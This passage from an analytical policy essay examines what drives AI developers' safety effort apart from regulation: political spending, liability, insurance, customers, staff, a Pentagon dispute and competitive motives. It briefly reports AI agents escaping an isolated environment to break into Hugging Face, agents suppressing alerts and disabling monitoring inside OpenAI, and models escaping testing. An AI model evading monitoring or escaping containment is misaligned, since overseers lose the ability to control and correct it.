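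Committees that favoured safety rules were also growing. Guardrails Alliance had raised only about $742,000 by the end of June, according to Inc. (2026). It announced another $1.65 million in October. A new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.

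Leading the Future spent cautiously in the general election, mostly on safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The biggest exception was the $4.8 million that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished the election with just over $20 million left.

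The election results can't be credited to support for AI safety alone. Democrats did very well that year, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by AI money from either side lost. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night, but people who oppose data centres may have no opinion about tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, the industry's political spending clearly failed to contain the threat of regulation, and may have increased it by attracting attention.

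### Companies, executives and staff

OpenAI says that it has never given money to a super PAC and that the Brockmans donated personally. Leading the Future's money should not be counted as OpenAI's spending, but the two organizations are less separate than OpenAI's statement suggests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Some people in AI policy also believe that Lehane chose one of its leaders.

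OpenAI's employees pushed the other way. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and another candidate, and that pressure from staff led Brockman to back down. Donations are therefore an unclear guide to the company's attitude to regulation, because its president and its employees supported opposite sides.

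Anthropic gave $20 million of its own money in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit connected to the Public First super PACs, and another $20 million in July. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation (WYSU (2026)). It barred the use of the money for elections, although a donation with that condition can free other donors' money for campaigns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

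Critics see self-interest here too. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, as saying that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". DuPont had the same motive in the case of CFCs, and Anthropic probably expects some return from spending $40 million. But the two networks are closer on policy than their battles suggest. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office notes that both support some guardrails and differ most over when federal law should override state law.

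### Whether political spending replaced safety effort

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying grew in every year from 2023, while their safety effort changed unevenly. The strongest evidence for substitution comes from 2025, when Leading the Future formed and OpenAI made some of its safeguards conditional on what competitors did. But developers also published new frameworks that year, and Anthropic, whose lobbying grew fastest, was asking for more regulation.

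The companies that fought regulation hardest did not consistently weaken their promises the most. Meta spends more on lobbying than any other developer and founded its own super PAC in 2025 to oppose state AI bills. Meta's transparency score fell sharply, but it published its first safety framework and improved in the Future of Life Institute's ratings. Anthropic paid to promote regulation but gave up the best-known pause commitment in the industry. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly backed SB 1047, yet xAI's safety score fell further than any other American developer's in 2026. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

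The third quarter of 2026 gives a slightly better test, because the threat of regulation rose quickly. OpenAI paused training twice and changed its position on binding rules, while the combined lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also rose. If lobbying had been replacing safety work, OpenAI could have responded with more lobbyists and kept its training schedule. This fits the example at the start of this section, in which a large enough threat makes both lobbying and safety work worthwhile, though the break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a separate reason for the pauses.

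## Motives other than the threat of regulation

In the worked example of bargaining, the developer chose two units of safety effort even when no law was expected, because that much effort was in its own interest. How much effort real developers would make without the threat of regulation depends on courts, insurers, customers, employees, the industry's shared reputation and, for some firms, the hope of burdening competitors. A few of these motives also depend on regulation.

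### Liability for harm

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, regardless of who is president. American liability law is mostly state law, so the revocation of Biden's order did not change it. If liability were the main motive, efforts to prevent injuries that a court could trace to a developer should not have declined in 2025.

Lawsuits over chatbots fit that prediction. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the following month, when the threat of federal AI safety rules was low. But legislators and federal officials were also looking into chatbots and children at the time, so the suit may not have been the only reason.

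The break-in at Hugging Face raised the question of who is liable for what AI agents do by themselves. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in in September 2026. The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a state law in force since January rules out the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The group still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. That may be difficult because the agents had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

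California's suit shows how liability can discourage openness. Boone reports that the attorney general quoted OpenAI's publications against it. One, from October, disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Another, a month later, found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less. But silence carries a legal risk too, because the state treats incidents that OpenAI admitted to investigators but had not made public as evidence of deception.

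Securities law favours disclosure more clearly. Anthropic's share prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The State of AI points out that warning of catastrophe used to help Anthropic's brand with little downside, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy the shares. The document discloses a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, possible liability for the actions of AI agents, and models that escaped testing (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). It also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could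 be too big*). This is good evidence that Anthropic expects to pay for some kinds of failure. It is weaker evidence of safety effort, because lawyers have reason to list every risk, whether or not the company is addressing it.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that developers will discount catastrophic risk for this reason. However, the most a developer can pay is higher than it used to be. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which is more than 250 times the $500 million in damage that counted as a "critical harm" under SB 1047.

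Suppose, though, that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $5 billion of harm a year. But a developer that can pay only $130 billion in damages would save an average of $650 million a year, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend the $2 billion.

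### Insurance

Insurance could fill this gap. If the developer in the example had to insure against the whole $1 trillion, and its insurer charged according to risk, the precaution would cut its premium by about $5 billion a year, so the developer would take the precaution.

However, insurance also makes people careless, since someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out two conditions under which insurers reduce harm anyway. The first is that companies would take too little care without insurance, perhaps because they couldn't pay for a disaster, are racing competitors or are overconfident. The second is that the insurer does enough to change their behaviour. It can inspect them, charge careless ones more, make them bear part of each loss, refuse to cover them, or pay for safety research.

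An insurer might promote safety better than its customers would. A fire-resistant house, for example, protects the houses next to it, but its owner gains nothing from protecting them. As LawAI explains, an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood does gain, so it has more reason to pay for fire safety than any single homeowner.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, finds that frontier AI meets the first condition, especially for catastrophes. For routine product faults, customers and courts already push companies to be careful, which leaves an insurer less to correct. Meeting the second condition would take a specialist like the neighbourhood insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, that covers a few major developers against catastrophe. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to emerge unless government requires developers to buy this cover and stops them from insuring themselves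 through a subsidiary. Insurance of this kind would therefore need a binding rule to get started, so it can't replace the threat of regulation when government is unwilling to act.

The insurance market has been moving away from Trout's proposal. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that by April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Semafor reported that even for a more ordinary claim, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Anthropic would pay some of the money from its own funds.

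Nuclear and cybersecurity insurance give some idea of what AI insurers could do if they came back. The pool of private insurers for American nuclear plants offers policies of only $500 million, according to Thomas, which is less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. With a policy that small, the precaution in the example would lower the developer's premium by about $2.5 million a year. Cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, but they have had some success in recent years, mostly by requiring familiar measures such as prompt software updates. AI insurers might likewise get careless developers to adopt basic security, but they would struggle to judge whether a new model is safe to train.

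The retreat of insurers has one benefit. A developer without insurance pays for its own accidents until its money runs out, so it has no moral hazard for losses it can afford. But hardly any developer's safety effort in 2025 can have come from its insurer's demands.

### Customers and reliability

Business customers want models that follow instructions, keep data private and don't break things. Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract them, according to Ortutay, and depends on a small number of large customers for much of its revenue. Safety effort that these customers value should continue through any change of government. It may have grown during the federal retreat, because companies were giving agents more access to their systems, and an agent that doesn't follow instructions can do far more damage than a chatbot that gives a bad answer.

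The record fits a commercial motive fairly well. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, improved their transparency scores in 2025, while Meta's and OpenAI's fell. Customers would also have noticed the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. This kind of safety work is also hard to separate from product development. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general abilities. A developer can therefore report progress on safety that it would have made anyway.

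Arbel also describes two carmakers that tried to sell safety. Ford offered seat belts in 1956 for an extra $9, gained no advantage over its competitors and scaled back the campaign. In 1959, Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let other manufacturers copy it, and its reputation for safety later made it one of the best-known brands in the industry. Federal law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, so Volvo was almost certainly not complying early.

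Volvo's success is encouraging, but a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, while much of the work in a safety framework protects strangers. A bank that uses a model to check contracts gains almost nothing from a test of whether it could help someone make a pathogen, and the bank can't easily tell whether the developer did the test well. Ford's experience suggests that safety can be hard to sell even to the people it protects.

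Some safety measures drive customers away. Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable users' data among the reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that additional safety testing could affect the company's competitive position. Customer demand therefore gives companies a strong motive to make models dependable, but a weak motive, or even a disincentive, to guard against rare catastrophes.

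### Staff and founders

A few thousand people can build frontier models, and competitors are always trying to hire them. If many of them care about safety, a developer that neglects it will find it harder to recruit and keep staff. Arbel suggests that prestige also encourages safety effort, because researchers compete for recognition and companies could use safety achievements to attract them.

Jacob Coxon's short career at Anthropic shows how a reputation for safety can help a company recruit, and the limits of that motive. According to The State of AI, Coxon joined the company in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned that September with a public warning, saying that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. A resignation like this means some lost talent and brief bad press, but it would take many more to hurt a company as much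 as falling a few months behind.

Staff also can't enforce most promises. OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would give a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Arbel, the team got only 1 or 2 per cent. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. So neither the employees' wishes nor a high threat of regulation was enough to make the company keep its promise. The promise was easy to break because outsiders could not see how much computing power the team received.

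Anthropic's founders have more power than its staff, and they have arranged to keep it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three safeguards against pressure from shareholders:

- **Legal purpose.** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.
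- **An outside trust.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.
- **Founder control.** A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders.

These arrangements allow Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit but don't require it to, because a duty to balance several interests sets no minimum for any of them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them, and he thinks the trust serves good governance more than AI safety. OpenAI's main company is also a public benefit corporation, but it has often behaved differently from Anthropic. How much safety these companies provide therefore depends largely on what their leaders believe.

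### The dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence that belief motivates safety effort is a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The department also declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

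Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

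Fear of regulation can't easily explain this refusal. No pending federal law would have forbidden the uses Anthropic objected to, and its refusal brought on government action it could have avoided. The refusal also goes against the prediction that a hostile government would lead developers to drop public conditions on how customers use their models. Anthropic may have expected some reward from employees and from customers who dislike military AI. But it could not have counted on that reward exceeding the loss of the federal government as a customer, so conviction is the more natural explanation.

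Yet in the same month, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic lost revenue and political goodwill by refusing the Pentagon, but in a long pause it could have lost its place among the leading developers. Its stated beliefs give it more reason to avoid the second loss. It argues in its constitution for Claude that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that position to others (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Someone who believes this can turn down a contract on principle but will be reluctant to pause alone. This kind of conviction does not weaken when a law becomes less likely, but it does not favour every kind of safety effort.

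### A reputation that developers share

An accident at one company can damage its competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models were not involved. This gives developers a reason to help each other avoid accidents and to pressure the most careless of them.

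The American nuclear industry acted on this motive after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, when the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Arbel describes the institute as a self-regulatory body that spread professional safety norms before regulators had written them down, and uses it to argue that a safety culture can come before safety rules.

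The threat of regulation probably explains much of this case as well. The industry already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could impose stricter rules on every plant. The companies cared about their reputation partly because a frightened public would demand such rules. The institute served both to protect their shared reputation and to head off tougher regulation. The institute also never had to oversee the industry alone. Thomas notes that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident, but that the commission still monitors the industry closely alongside the institute.

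Nuclear companies also found it easier to cooperate than AI developers do. Most were local monopolies that sold electricity to different customers, so they could share safety lessons without losing business to each other. AI developers sell to the same customers. When one publishes a safety technique, its competitors can use it for free, and an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law. Most of the large developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk, but Thomas points out that membership is voluntary and xAI has not joined.

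If shared reputation were a strong motive, developers should have kept up their joint efforts during the federal retreat and increased them after an accident. The break-in at Hugging Face led to more talk of cooperation and to the White House accord, but by early December 2026 it had not led to anything like the nuclear institute. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so it may have been too small an accident to test the idea.

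### Rules that burden competitors

Some firms volunteer safety effort because they want a law. In 2008, the economist Vincenzo Denicolò described one way this could work. The government doesn't know how much a cleaner technology costs, so a firm adopts it voluntarily to show that it is affordable. The government then requires every firm to use it, which puts competitors that find it more expensive at a disadvantage. DuPont's early promise to stop making CFCs had a similar effect.

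For example, suppose a safeguard costs a careful developer $20 million, and a law requiring it would slow down a careless competitor and earn the careful developer an extra $60 million in profit. If the law can't pass unless the careful developer adopts the safeguard first, doing so is profitable only if the law then has more than a one in three chance of passing. If government became unwilling to legislate, this developer would stop volunteering, and so would a firm that had volunteered to prevent a law.

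Competitors and White House officials describe Anthropic's warnings as a strategy for slowing competitors "under the cover of safety", in the words of Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?*. Some facts support this view. Anthropic has spent $40 million on promoting regulation, and SB 53 made much of its existing practice compulsory. Its September 2026 calls for a slowdown also came during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch, when its models had lost ground to competitors'. A company in that position has more to gain if everyone slows down.

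Several other facts fit this explanation poorly. OpenAI joined the same calls in September, when demand for Astra exceeded supply. The rules Anthropic asked for would have applied to Anthropic too, and the government used its powers against Anthropic first. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists "disproportionate regulatory action" among the possible consequences of the company's safety stance. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, so this warning is weaker evidence than the June Commerce letter.

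Lansing criticises Anthropic for opposing SB 1047 and then endorsing the much weaker SB 53, though Anthropic's final position on SB 1047 was milder than opposition. The contrast suggests that Anthropic was not trying to burden its competitors as much as possible, since a company with that aim should have preferred SB 1047, with its liability and audits. It is consistent with wanting a rule that placed no burden on Anthropic itself, because SB 53 mostly required what the company was already doing. SB 53 would also have added little burden for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks too, and somewhat more for xAI.

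Anthropic may well have been influenced by the hope of an advantage over competitors when it decided which rules to support and when. That hope does not explain why it refused the Pentagon's demands, because refusing burdened no competitor and left the government's business to companies that would accept its terms.

### Which kinds of effort these motives can sustain

The motives overlap most on work to prevent visible, traceable failures in products people pay for, and least on work to prevent rare disasters that would mostly harm strangers.

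| Motive | Effort it can sustain without a threat of regulation | Effort it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Preventing injuries that a court could trace to the developer | Precautions against disasters too large to pay for; frank reports |
| Insurance | Basic security practices, where insurers offer cover | Nearly everything specific to frontier models |
| Customers | Reliable, obedient and secure models | Tests for weapons risks; safeguards that inconvenience buyers |
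| Staff and founders | Safety research; refusing particular uses | Anything they think would cost the company its place at the frontier |
| Shared reputation | Common standards and exchange of warnings | Expensive work by one company alone |
| Advantage over competitors | Very little, since it depends on a law being possible | Hidden work, which cannot persuade government of anything |

A unilateral pause is the safety measure most exposed to competition, because it sends customers to competitors and gives up the lead that founders believe they need. Courts rarely reward a company for avoiding an accident, and insurers don't yet offer a discount for pausing. A pause might protect the industry's reputation, but only if the other developers avoid accidents too. Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will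 slow its development only if the whole industry does.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 and Anthropic's delay in November were short stops to repair known faults. Continuing without a repair could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and angry staff, so each company had several reasons of its own to stop for a few weeks. Those reasons no longer apply once the fault is fixed. They don't give a developer a reason to keep waiting when a model might be dangerous in a way that nobody has yet been able to show, which is the situation that pause commitments were written for.
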